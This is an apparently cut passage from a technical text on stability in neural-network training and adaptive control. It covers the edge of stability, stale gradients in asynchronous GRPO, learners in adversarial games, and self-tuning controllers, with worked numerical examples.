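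With many weights, the curvature differs by direction. The matrix of all second derivatives of the loss is called the *Hessian*, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along directions in which deviations evolve independently. The largest eigenvalue is the *sharpness*. If the curvatures are 20 and 1, a learning rate of η = 0.09 gives multipliers of −0.8 and 0.91, and both deviations die out. At η = 0.11 the first multiplier becomes −1.2, and the weights diverge. The high-curvature direction therefore limits the learning rate. Training time depends on the low-curvature direction, where each tenfold reduction in the deviation takes about 24 steps at η = 0.09.

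Where the curvature is negative, L is positive at every learning rate. The weights are then near the top of a ridge, and training should move them away from it.

### Finding the sharpness of a large network

The Hessian of a network with 10 million weights has 100 trillion entries, too many to store. *Power iteration* finds the sharpness without storing them. It starts with a random vector of length one, multiplies it by the Hessian, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the sharpest direction, so the vector turns towards that direction and the factor by which it is stretched approaches the sharpness. With curvatures of 20 and 1 and a starting vector with equal components along both directions, the first three estimates are 14.2, 19.98 and 20.00.

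The product of the Hessian and a direction is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in that direction. Marion (2026) notes in *Edge Flow* that software can calculate this product directly, with about as much computation as one gradient evaluation. Ten products every hundred steps would add about 10% to the computation needed for training. Using a sample of the data reduces the computation, but the result is then the curvature for that sample.

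If the two largest curvatures are close, say 20 and 19, power iteration takes about 45 matrix-vector products to make one component of the direction ten times the other. The estimated curvature lies between 19 and 20 from the start, which is usually accurate enough. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, so the analyst also has to check that it is positive.

Each step of gradient descent multiplies the deviation along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. Once the sharpness, which is the largest λ, exceeds 2/η, the deviation along the sharpest direction grows fastest and soon dominates the oscillation.

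### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that the sharpness usually does not stay below 2/η throughout successful training. They trained networks on the full set of examples at every step, which removes sampling noise, and measured the sharpness as they went.

Their first network had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. At η = 0.01 the limit on sharpness is 200. The sharpness rose steadily to that value, and the weights then began to make increasingly large oscillations along the sharpest direction, as the formula predicts. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss fluctuated over short periods but fell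 over longer ones. The researchers named this regime the *edge of stability*.

The same pattern appeared in eleven network designs trained on the same images, each with two loss functions, and in three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. It also appeared in a Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, trained on Wikipedia text. When the learning rate for one network was cut from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, the sharpness began to rise at once and stopped at the new limit of 300. This suggests that the learning rate had been limiting the sharpness.

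Staying below the limit is possible but slow. When the team trained a standard VGG network with steps small enough to follow the slope exactly, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable throughout, training would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a rate of 0.16, where the sharpness limit is 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps.

The sharpness rises much less in shallow or very wide networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it often drops near the end of training. Nobody has fully explained why training raises the sharpness.

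### How oscillation lowers the gain

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) explained why training at the edge of stability does not diverge, and called the mechanism *self-stabilisation*. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) gives a short version of the argument. It requires approximating the loss with one more term than a parabola has, because a parabola has constant curvature.

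1. Training raises the sharpness S above 2/η, so L in the sharpest direction falls below −2.
2. The weights oscillate along that direction with a growing displacement x.
3. The slope at the displaced point has three main parts. They are the slope at the centre of the oscillation, a restoring part proportional to xS, and a part equal to ½x² times the slope of the sharpness itself.
4. The displacement changes sign on every step, so the restoring parts nearly cancel over two steps. The square x² is always positive, so the last part accumulates. It moves the weights towards lower sharpness, as if gradient descent were also running on S with a learning rate of ½ηx².
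5. Once S drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks, the push towards lower sharpness fades, and training raises S again.

A loss with two weights shows the cycle. Let the loss be ½sx² − 2s, a valley in which x is the position across the floor and s the position along it. Moving along the valley lowers the floor but also narrows the valley, because s is the curvature across it. With η = 0.1, gradient descent gives

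x(t+1) = (1 − 0.1s) x(t),
s(t+1) = s(t) + 0.2 − 0.05x(t)²,

where s on the right of the first line is the current value. The limit is again 20. The table starts from x = 1 and s = 20.

| Step | Curvature s | L | Size of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | −2.00 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 21.3 | −2.13 | 2.1 |
| 18 | 19.6 | −1.96 | 3.7 |
| 23 | 18.1 | −1.81 | 1.9 |
| 36 | 20.1 | −2.01 | 0.4 |

If the curvature had stayed at 21.3, the oscillation would have grown without end. Instead the oscillation widened the valley and brought the gain back inside the stable range. Unlike the learning rule that raised its own correction gain g past 2, this loop lowers its gain when the error grows, so the outer loop has negative feedback exactly where the inner one becomes unstable. (The gain changer in the X-15 rocket plane also worked near the limit of stability, but its engineers designed it to.)

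### Averaging out the oscillation

The oscillations are hard to predict, especially when several curvatures have reached the limit and their oscillations interact. Cohen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by predicting only the average path, which they call the *central flow*. The average displacement is zero, so the oscillation affects this path only through its mean square, σ². To find σ², they assume that the sharpness stays exactly at 2/η. This requires the oscillation to lower the sharpness as fast as training raises it, which happens at only one value of σ². In the valley example, 0.2 − 0.05σ² must be zero, so σ² = 4 and the typical displacement is 2.

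The central flow follows the slope of the loss, except that it drops any component that would raise the sharpness past the limit. The learning rate therefore determines both the speed of travel and which regions of weight space the learner can enter. The loss never rises along the central flow, even when the measured loss jumps from step to step, so the loss along the flow can serve as a Lyapunov function for the average path.

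The researchers compared the central flow with real training runs on six architectures, including convolutional networks, Transformers and the sequence model Mamba. The image networks were trained on part of CIFAR-10, and the sequence models were trained to sort. In most cases the weights predicted by the central flow stayed close to the real ones, much closer than those predicted by a path that ignored the oscillations. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss.

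The derivation is informal, and the tests used small networks because the calculation takes a lot of computing power. The theory's accuracy declined at high learning rates, with cross-entropy loss, and in networks with components whose response changes abruptly, such as ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. At very high rates, real training sometimes diverged partway through, which never happens under the central flow. The theory assumes that self-stabilisation succeeds, so engineers cannot use it to predict when self-stabilisation will fail.

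### Overshoot, timescales and the pull towards the limit

In the valley example, the curvature peaked at step 11 but the oscillation peaked only at step 18, because an oscillation takes time to grow. The central flow leaves out this delay. Marion includes it in a model with three linked equations, for the centre of the oscillation, its direction and its size. The size grows at a rate proportional to S − 2/η, so it lags behind the sharpness, which overshoots the limit and then swings around it by smaller and smaller amounts. The model reproduced this overshoot in several small networks, whereas the central flow held the sharpness flat at the limit.

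The overshoot is larger when less oscillation is present as the sharpness reaches the limit. If the valley example starts from x = 0.001 instead of 1, the curvature climbs to 26 before it starts to fall, and the oscillation reaches 13 instead of 3.7. In tests on a small network, a larger minimum oscillation in Marion's model reduced both the overshoot and the loss spike. Finer steps for the centre of the oscillation also suppressed the spike. Marion suggests adding a little noise along the sharpest direction in large training runs, though nobody has yet shown that this works at scale.

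In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) studies when the central flow is an exact limit rather than an approximation. Berthier models the loss as a steep valley plus a gentle slope of relative strength ε, which gives three separate timescales. The weights jump across the valley at every step, the sharpness cycles over roughly 1/√ε steps, and the learner moves along the valley over roughly 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these timescales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε shrinks, the learner's path approaches the central flow. Berthier derives these results by matching terms of equal size, without bounding the error, and so presents them as well-supported conjectures.

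Berthier also found a case in which the central flow fails. If nothing disturbs the weights across the valley, the oscillation almost dies out during the stable phase. The sharpness then rises far beyond the limit before self-stabilisation begins, and the correction is so strong that training diverges. A little disturbance therefore makes the loop safer, because it leaves some oscillation for the negative feedback to amplify, which agrees with Marion's result about the minimum oscillation.

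The cycles grow in the valley example, since the second cycle starts from a displacement of about 0.4 instead of 1. In Berthier's version, they shrink if the valley's two walls differ enough in steepness. Real networks seem to damp the cycles while only one curvature is at the limit. When a second curvature reaches the limit, the fluctuations persist, because an oscillation along a single fixed direction generally cannot hold both curvatures in place.

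Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, objects that all such accounts start near the limit and do not explain why training goes there. Litman's alternative begins with an exact formula for the change in loss on one step. Adding it up over a whole run gives

average curvature = 2/η − 2 × (total fall in loss) / (sum of squared step lengths).

The average covers the curvature along each step and gives longer steps more weight. When η = 0.1 and the loss falls by 5 in total, the average curvature is 10 if the squared step lengths add up to 1, and 19 if they add up to 10. If a run keeps taking long steps while its loss stays bounded, its average curvature must therefore approach 2/η, which is 20 in this example.

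The theorem depends mainly on the condition about long steps. For the parabola with λ = 5, the steps shrink so fast that their squares add up to only 33.3, the loss falls by 250, and the formula gives an average curvature of 5. The theorem thus explains the rise in curvature by assuming that a network's steps stay long, but it does not explain why they stay long.

### Minibatches, momentum and Adam

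Most training uses *minibatches*, small random samples of the data, because a gradient over all the examples takes a lot of computation. The sharpness then does not settle at a value predictable from the training settings. Cohen and colleagues confirmed in 2021 that larger learning rates and smaller batches keep the sharpness lower. They also found that training adapts to its step size. An average step sometimes raised the loss and sometimes lowered it, while a smaller step or a larger batch at the same point would have lowered it consistently. Engineers using minibatches can therefore treat 2/η as a reference value, but a sharpness below it does not prove stability.

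*Momentum* adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, so the loop's state must include the previous step. The two common forms of momentum have exact stability limits when each step uses the full training data.

| Method | Limit on the sharpness | With η = 0.1 and β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 2/η | 20 |
| Polyak momentum | (2 + 2β)/η | 38 |
| Nesterov momentum | (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)) | 13.6 |

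In the 2021 experiments, the sharpness also rose to these limits and levelled off. With β = 0.9, Polyak momentum has nearly twice the limit of plain gradient descent at the same learning rate η, but it also takes steps ten times as long along a steady slope.

Adam, one of the most widely used methods, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Without momentum it is called RMSProp. Its loop gain depends on η times the *effective sharpness*, which is the largest curvature after this rescaling. For RMSProp, the limit on this product is 2. The gain rises when the curvature grows, and also when the gradients shrink as training succeeds, which lengthens the steps. RMSProp can therefore reach this limit even on a parabola, where the curvature is constant.

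Oscillation lowers the effective sharpness by pushing the weights towards lower curvature and by enlarging the gradients, which shortens the steps. In a simplified version with one step size for all the weights, the central-flow analysis shows that the average step settles at 2/S, the longest stable step, whatever η the designer chose. A higher η still speeds up training in the long run, because it strengthens the push towards flatter regions, where longer steps are stable. When Cohen and colleagues removed that push from their equations, training slowed over the long run.

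For Adam, the Polyak formula gives a limit of (2 + 2β)/(1 − β) on the effective sharpness if the rescaling changes slowly. This limit is 38 for the usual β = 0.9, and Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues reported in 2022 that the effective sharpness settles near that value in full-batch Adam. All these limits hold when each gradient is computed from the current weights, and stale gradients lower them.

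### Warm-up, decay and clipping

An engineer who can measure the sharpness S can set η = 1/S at every step. This fixes L at −1 in the sharpest direction, the gain at which a loop settles fastest. When Cohen and colleagues tried this rule, it did clearly worse than keeping η fixed at 1 divided by the initial sharpness, even though the fixed rate often raised the loss. The rule kept shortening the steps as the sharpness rose. Common practical methods control the gain less strictly.

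*Warm-up* starts with a low learning rate and raises it over the first part of training. Suppose a new network has a sharpness of 100. At η = 0.1, L is −10 and each step multiplies a deviation by −9. At η = 0.01, L is −1. As η then rises to 0.1, the sharpness limit for stability falls gradually from 200 to 20, which gives self-stabilisation time to lower the curvature through small oscillations. Lewkowycz and colleagues found in 2020 that a network that starts above the limit sometimes jumps to a flatter region instead of diverging, but warm-up does not rely on such a jump. A steady ramp over 1,000 steps makes about as much progress as 500 steps at the full rate, so warm-up loses only about 500 steps.

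*Decay* lowers the learning rate later in training. At a curvature of 20, halving η from 0.1 to 0.05 changes L from −2 to −1, and the oscillation stops almost immediately. The loss also drops, because the oscillation had been keeping the weights up on the valley walls, which added σ²/η = 40 to the average loss in the valley example. The wider margin may not last, because the sharpness can now rise towards the new limit of 40. Halving η also halves the distance each step covers, so engineers usually leave decay until late in training. Averaging the weights over recent steps removes much of the oscillation without slowing the learner, though it leaves the loop gain unchanged.

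*Gradient clipping* shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length. Gradients near the equilibrium are too small to be clipped, so clipping does not change L there. In the first table, the loop with λ = 25 and η = 0.1 diverged. If its gradient is clipped at 50, no step is longer than 5, and a weight that starts at x = 1 moves to −1.5, 2.25 and −2.75, then keeps alternating between 2.25 and −2.75. The oscillation is now bounded, but the equilibrium is as unstable as before. Clipping on nearly every step therefore suggests that the gain is too high. Clipping also slows a stable loop that starts far from its minimum. With λ = 5 and a start at x = 100, the clipped learner takes 18 steps to come within 10 of the minimum, while the unclipped one takes 4.

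## Allowing for delay and for learners that react to each other

Most of the corrections so far depended on the current deviation. In practice, measuring, computing and transmitting take time, so a correction may depend on an older deviation. If that deviation is d cycles old, the accumulating loop becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−d),

where k is the strength of the correction, so L = −k. In the table, k is 0.8 and a disturbance moves the state from 0 to 10 at cycle 0.

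| Delay d | x from cycle 0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 2, 0.4, 0.08, 0.02 | settles |
| 1 | 10, 10, 2, −6, −7.6, −2.8, 3.3, 5.5, 2.9 | rings (oscillates while shrinking) |
| 2 | 10, 10, 10, 2, −6, −14, −15.6, −10.8, 0.4, 12.9, 21.5 | oscillates with growing size |

With d = 2, the state has fallen to 2 by cycle 3, but the correction still responds to the value of 10 from cycle 1 and subtracts 8. At cycle 4 the state is −6 and needs to rise, but the delayed correction responds to the 10 from cycle 2 and subtracts another 8, pushing the state in the wrong direction.

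The largest stable k follows from the borderline case, in which x is a wave of constant size that advances by an angle θ each cycle. The change in x from one cycle to the next is then a wave 2 sin(θ/2) times as large, running 90° + θ/2 ahead of x. The correction is a wave k times as large as x. Its minus sign puts it 180° ahead, and the delay takes off dθ. The correction and the change are the same thing, so their angles and sizes must match:

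90° + θ/2 = 180° − dθ, which gives θ = 180°/(2d+1) and k = 2 sin(π/(2(2d+1))).

| Delay d | Largest stable k | Period of the borderline oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 cycles |
| 1 | 1 | 6 cycles |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 cycles |
| 10 | 0.15 | 42 cycles |

For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the limit. The period is 4d + 2 cycles, where d is the delay, so an oscillation with a period about four times a known delay suggests that the delay is causing it.

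With delay, a pure replacing loop, x(t+1) = L x(t−d) + u, still settles whenever L lies between −1 and 1, but more slowly. In an accumulating loop with positive feedback, delay slows the runaway growth but does not stop it. With L = +0.1, a delay of ten cycles lengthens the doubling time from about 7 cycles to 12.

### Phase lag and stability margins

Engineers often describe delay in terms of frequency. They cut the loop, feed in a steady wave and compare it with the wave that returns. *Phase lag* is the angle by which the returning wave trails the original. In the delayed loop, a wave that advances by θ each cycle returns with

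size k/(2 sin(θ/2)) and lag 90° + (d + ½)θ,

leaving aside the 180° that the minus sign contributes. (This gain includes the accumulation from cycle to cycle, which L leaves out.) At a lag of 180°, the delay and the minus sign together make a full turn, and the returning wave reinforces the original.

The *gain margin* is the factor by which k could rise before that reinforcing wave returned at full size. The *phase margin* is the extra lag the loop can tolerate at the frequency where the returning wave is as large as the original. For k = 0.8, the margins are as follows.

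| Delay d | Gain margin | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 66° |
| 1 | 1.25 | 19° |
| 2 | 0.77 | −28° |

The wave that determines the phase margin advances by 47° per cycle, so the 66° at d = 0 would be used up by 1.4 cycles of delay. Amplifier designers usually aim for a phase margin of 45° to 60°, because a loop with only a few degrees rings for a long time and small changes in its parts can make it unstable. For delays of one cycle or more, 45° means keeping k at about half its limit. (Phase lag can also destabilise the MIT rule, an early method for tuning controllers in operation.)

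In 1921 the German physicist Heinrich Barkhausen stated that a linear loop can sustain a steady wave only at a frequency where the wave returns at its original size and in phase. With d = 1 and k = 1 this happens at 60° per cycle, and the state repeats 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0.

A loop can be stable even if a wave returns in phase and larger than it left. Such a wave does imply instability in the delayed loop above, where the lag only rises with frequency and the gain only falls. But suppose that a controller accumulates the error three times over and combines the sums so that a wave of frequency ω returns K(1 + ω²)/ω³ times as large, with a lag of 270° − 2 arctan ω. At ω = 1 the lag is 180° and the wave returns in phase, 2K times as large. The loop is stable with K = 1, when this wave returns twice as large, and diverges with K = 0.25, when it returns half as large.

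Engineers measure this gain with waves of constant size, but a growing oscillation returns with a different size and phase than a constant wave would. Instability requires a growing oscillation that exactly reproduces itself. In this example, no such oscillation exists at K = 1, but one does at K = 0.25. Nyquist's criterion gives the right answer in both cases because it uses the whole curve.

### Stale gradients

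Large training runs divide the work among many machines. In *asynchronous* training, each machine sends in its gradient as soon as it is ready, but by then the others have changed the weights. Along a direction of curvature λ, training with gradients that are τ updates old follows the delayed loop with k = ηλ and d = τ. The limit on sharpness falls from 2/η to (2/η) sin(π/(4τ+2)). At η = 0.1, the limit is 20 without delay, 10 with a delay of one update, and 0.48 with a delay of 32.

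Giladi, Nacson and colleagues derived this limit in *At Stability's Edge* (2019) and tested it on an image network. They trained the network without delay for 10,000 passes through the data, then introduced a delay, changed the learning rate and checked whether the weights left the minimum. The largest learning rate at which the weights stayed there was inversely proportional to the delay, as the formula predicts.

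In full training runs with a delay of 32, another network reached only 10% accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. Dividing the learning rate by the delay raised accuracy to 88.6%, compared with 90.4% for undelayed training with equally large batches. With 30% more training, the delayed network's accuracy reached 91.7%. Standard momentum lowered the stability limit further. On the larger ImageNet dataset, turning momentum off reduced the error under delay from 28.1% to 25.5%, compared with 23.8% without delay.

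Always dividing the learning rate by the delay can slow training unnecessarily. For pipelines in which each machine holds a different group of layers, *PipeMare* (2019) divides the learning rate by the delay early in training, then gradually returns to the normal schedule, whose steps are small by then.

A delay does little harm while the gradient barely changes. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) shows that delayed training closely follows the undelayed path if the path is nearly straight and the gradient is much larger than its noise. Delay is dangerous in the sharp directions, where the gradient reverses within a few updates. *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier* (2026) argues that large-scale language-model training can tolerate a delay of one update. In its convergence bound, the delay is always multiplied by the learning rate,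 so small steps limit the harm.

### Answers from an older copy

In reinforcement learning of language models, training data can also arrive late. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely. Synchronous training waits for the slowest answer in each batch. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by letting an older copy of the model keep writing while the learner updates its weights. The *lag* is the number of updates between that copy and the learner.

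The delay formula does not apply directly, because the learner computes each gradient at its current weights and only the answers are old. It is still reasonable to expect a longer lag to require a smaller learning rate. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, tested this on two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems. They refreshed the older copy every S updates and made no correction for its age. Both models gave the same results. The table shows the update at which the reward collapsed.

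| Updates between copies, S | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run with Sη at or below 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ was stable, and every run with Sη at or above 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ collapsed. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate only doubled the time to failure, so a run that improves for longer at a smaller learning rate may still be unstable. To rule out a late collapse, the researchers ran the 3-billion model at S = 32 and η = 8 × 10⁻⁸ for about 1,400 updates, more than three times the expected collapse time, and it remained stable.

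The collapse times do not appear to depend on S, but the measurement is coarse. It records collapse only when a newly copied model shows it, so the earliest time it can record at S = 32 is 32. Most settings also had only one run, although three runs of the 3-billion-parameter model at S = 32 agreed.

Song and colleagues explain the boundary with positive feedback. Old answers bias the gradient, and the bias can grow with the distance the weights have moved since the last copy. If the bias points the same way as that movement, it prolongs it. Let s, between 0 and 1, measure how consistently the updates point in one direction. In a simple version of the model, s changes from one copy to the next by

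s → γs/√(1 + γ²s²),

where γ is proportional to the average lag times η. For small s this is a replacing loop with gain γ. At γ = 0.5, s falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and then towards zero. At γ = 2 it rises from 0.1 to 0.20, 0.37 and 0.59, and levels off at 0.87. A smaller learning rate can stop this positive feedback because γ needs only to fall below one. However, the model assumes that the bias reinforces the movement and that its direction survives each new copy. The team's proof limits the size of the bias but not its sign.

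### Where other experiments failed

In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) kept the learning rate fixed and varied the lag in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Training was stable without lag but collapsed near update 220 at a lag of 8, near 150 at 16 and near 130 at 32. Unlike in the Llama runs, a longer lag made training collapse sooner. The two experiments used different models, and one held the lag constant while the other let it build up between copies, so they do not show which difference explains the conflicting results.

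In both experiments, successive gradients became more aligned before collapse. At a lag of 16, Xu and colleagues saw this about 70 updates before the collapse and called it a leading indicator. Song and colleagues found it less reliable. Near the stability boundary, the alignment fell to the level of a stable run and rose again only around the collapse.

In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in a larger model, with 30 billion parameters. Its test score stayed near 0.30 at a lag of 1, but at a lag of 8 it peaked near 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14 by update 449. They also point out that the lag doesn't fully determine the mismatch between the old copy and the learner, because the software that writes the answers and the software that trains on them can give different probabilities even with identical weights.

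*Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) found a much later threshold in a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Uncorrected GRPO ended at 74% to 78% accuracy when the copy generating answers was refreshed every 64 updates, but at 10% to 28% when it was refreshed every 96. In the second case, accuracy began to fall after about 80 updates, before the first refresh. All the answers up to that point came from the initial model, so the collapse did not need feedback through new answers.

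Pan's stable setting had an Sη of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, about 40 times the level at which the Llama runs collapsed, so the boundary from one training system cannot be applied to another. Pan's runs also lasted only 100 updates. In a longer run with the same refresh interval, accuracy peaked at 82% and ended at 72%.

Small lags can be harmless. *DORA* (2026) capped the lag at 3 and compared answers from the current model with answers one update old. The older answers were correct 55.6% of the time and the current ones 58.9%, but the gap disappeared among questions of similar difficulty. Harder questions need longer answers, and the model is more likely to be updated before a longer answer is finished. The comparison measured the quality of the answers, but did not test whether training on them is stable.

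### Corrections for old answers

*Importance weighting* multiplies the update for each token (a word or part of a word) by the ratio of the learner's probability for that token to the older copy's. In Pan's experiment, capping this ratio at 2 kept accuracy between 76% and 79% at the interval where uncorrected training collapsed. The same correction had appeared to fail completely in an earlier test with a second training program, but that program's queue had made it train on its first batch 33 times. The correction worked when each update used a new batch.

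*Clipping* stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once the ratio has moved too far from one. Yang and colleagues narrow the permitted range for the tenth or so of tokens in each batch with the largest mismatch. Their best variant scored 35.8% on a mathematics competition at a lag of 1 and 34.8% at a lag of 8. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) finds that tight clipping also discards useful information, and that widening the range restored fast early learning. It traces collapse to tokens in poor answers when the learner has already made those tokens much less likely. Lowering their probability again resembles the late correction at the start of this section.

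Xu and colleagues modify the gradient itself. When successive gradients are too closely aligned, their method shrinks the part that repeats the previous direction, and it skips the update if the alignment is extreme. At a lag of 16, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 48.0% to 53.7%, almost matching the 53.8% reached without lag.

Studies disagree on how much lag these corrections can handle. *Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method, M2PO, remained stable on data at least 256 updates old, but in Xu and colleagues' tests the same method was unstable at a lag of 16 updates. The learning rate might explain the difference, since lag alone does not determine stability. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) trained a small model for 6,000 updates at a lag of about 4, and a 30-billion-parameter model at a lag of about 8, without collapse. In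 the same comparison, GRPO had two sharp drops at a lag of only 1, so even a short lag did not guarantee smooth training.

Another option is to discard answers that are too old. But slow answers tend to be long, and *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns that such a filter can favour short responses. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while the model writes an answer from the lag while the finished answer waits for training. Shortening the wait reduces the delay without penalising long answers.

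### Two learners in one loop

When two learners react to each other, instability can arise even if each would be stable alone. In the game xy, one learner changes x to make the product xy smaller, and the other changes y to make it larger. If both take gradient steps at the same time,

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηy(t),
y(t+1) = y(t) + ηx(t).

If y is held at zero, x stays where it is, and vice versa, but when both update, they spiral outwards. Squaring and adding the two update equations shows that each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). The distance doubles in about 139 steps at η = 0.1 and about 13,900 at η = 0.01, so a smaller learning rate slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it.

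The feedback around the pair is negative, because a rise in y lowers x, which then lowers y. But each learner accumulates its changes, which delays the signal by 90° plus half a step. The two delays add up to 180° plus the angle the wave advances in one step, so the total lag is more than 180° at every frequency. At η = 0.1 the phase margin is −5.7°.

This game is a simple model of a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which a generator learns to make realistic images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) uses it to show how adversarial training can fail even when each player's task looks harmless. A real GAN has curvature that the game xy lacks, so the game illustrates one cause of instability but can't be used to predict whether a particular network will diverge.

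### Alternating, damping and separating the speeds

If the second learner updates after the first, using the new x, the loop has one less step of delay. The lag is then exactly 180° and the phase margin is zero. For any η below 2, the learners circle the equilibrium without settling or spiralling outwards. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) calls this a limit cycle, although its size depends on the starting point.

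According to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021), people who train GANs mostly use alternating updates. These have to run one after the other, whereas simultaneous updates can run in parallel. Under alternating updates, the players' average position over time moves towards equilibrium, but the players themselves keep circling.

*Damping* gives each learner negative feedback. If a pull of strength r draws both variables towards zero, simultaneous steps converge when η is below 2r/(1 + r²). At η = 0.1, r has to exceed about 0.05, and with r = 0.1 their distance from equilibrium halves every 139 steps. As with regularisation in value learning, the pull can move the equilibrium. If the correct answer is x = y = 1, the learners settle at about 1.09 and 0.89 under a pull of 0.1.

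A designer can also let one learner adapt much faster than the other, so that the slow one responds to a partner that has nearly settled. Slowly updated target networks use the same idea. This *separation of time scales* does not help in the game xy, because the fast learner has no resting point. With learning rates of 0.1 and 0.001, the distance from equilibrium still doubles about every 13,900 steps.

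It works if the fast learner settles when the slow one is held still, and if its response then gives the slow learner negative feedback. Suppose that the two learners follow

x(t+1) = x(t) + p(x(t) − y(t)),
y(t+1) = y(t) + q(x(t) − ½y(t)).

On its own, x runs away, but if y adapts quickly, it settles near 2x, which turns the update for x into −px. When p = q = 0.01, the pair diverges, and the deviation doubles about every 275 steps. Raising q to 0.1 makes the pair converge, with the deviation halving about every 34 steps. The pair is stable when q > 2p/(1 − p), so y has to adapt slightly more than twice as fast as x. Reversing the speeds makes the pair diverge faster, so a designer has to know which learner should adapt faster.

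## Controllers that tune themselves while running a machine

*Adaptive control* is the branch of engineering that designs controllers, such as an autopilot that learns in flight, which adjust their own gains while running a machine whose properties the designer only partly knows. The controller and the machine, called the *plant*, form the inner loop, and the rule that adjusts the gains forms the learning loop. Some of these rules come with a proof that both loops stay stable together. Each proof rests on assumptions about the plant, and most of the field's famous failures involved plants that did not meet them.

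### A rule with a proof

Suppose the state x of a plant follows

dx/dt = ax + u,

where u is the control signal. If a is positive, x runs away when left alone. The designer does not know a, and chooses the control u = −θx with an adjustable gain θ. Then dx/dt = (a − θ)x, and x dies out if θ is larger than a. The learning rule is

dθ/dt = gx²,

where g sets the speed of learning. The gain rises for as long as there is any deviation.

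The proof uses a Lyapunov function that covers x and θ together. Choose any number θ* larger than a, and let

V = x²/2 + (θ − θ*)²/(2g).

Its rate of change is x(dx/dt) + (θ − θ*)(dθ/dt)/g. Substituting the two equations gives (a − θ)x² + (θ − θ*)x², and θ cancels, leaving

dV/dt = (a − θ*)x².

This is negative whenever x is not zero. V therefore never rises, so neither x nor θ can grow without limit. Because V also cannot fall below zero, the total of x² over time is limited, and x must converge to zero. The controller never uses θ*, which appears only in the proof.

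The proof does not give the gain's final value. Setting θ* = a makes V constant, so gx² + (θ − a)² keeps its starting value. With a = 1, starting from x = 1 and θ = 0, this gives the following results.

| Learning speed g | Largest x | Final gain θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.05 | 2.005 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 1.005 | 11.05 |

Any gain above 1 would have been enough. Fast learning limits the deviation but leaves the gain far higher than necessary, and the rule cannot lower it.

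### Three broken assumptions

The derivation assumes that the plant responds to u in the expected direction. If the control connection is reversed, then dx/dt = ax − u = (a + θ)x, and every rise in θ makes x grow faster. With a = g = 1 and the same starting values, x always equals θ + 1, so dx/dt = x² and x = 1/(1 − t). x therefore becomes infinite after one second, whereas without a controller it would have reached only 2.7.

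The equations also leave out noise. Suppose gusts repeatedly knock x from 0 to 1 or −1, each after the effect of the previous one has died away. Every gust adds g to the constant above. With a = g = 1, the gain θ reaches 11 after 100 gusts and 101 after 10,000, and it keeps rising with each further gust. This *parameter drift* is hard to notice because it improves the plant's behaviour, with x returning towards 0 faster after each gust.

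Drift becomes dangerous if the plant has a lag that the designer left out of the model. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) gives the highest stable gain for this plant when the control signal passes through a second-order lag before reaching it. If the lag has two stages in series, each smoothing the signal over about 0.1 seconds, and a = 1, the inner loop is stable only for θ between 1 and 16.2.

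With the lag, the gain reaches 16.2 after roughly 30 gusts instead of about 230, because each gust sets off a longer response and raises θ by more. Beyond this limit, x oscillates with growing amplitude, so x² grows and θ rises even faster. The learning loop's feedback has changed from negative to positive, as it did for the accumulating loop when its learning rule raised the correction gain past 2. V can't be used to predict this change because it includes x and θ but not the state of the lag.

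### The MIT rule and the Rohrs counterexample

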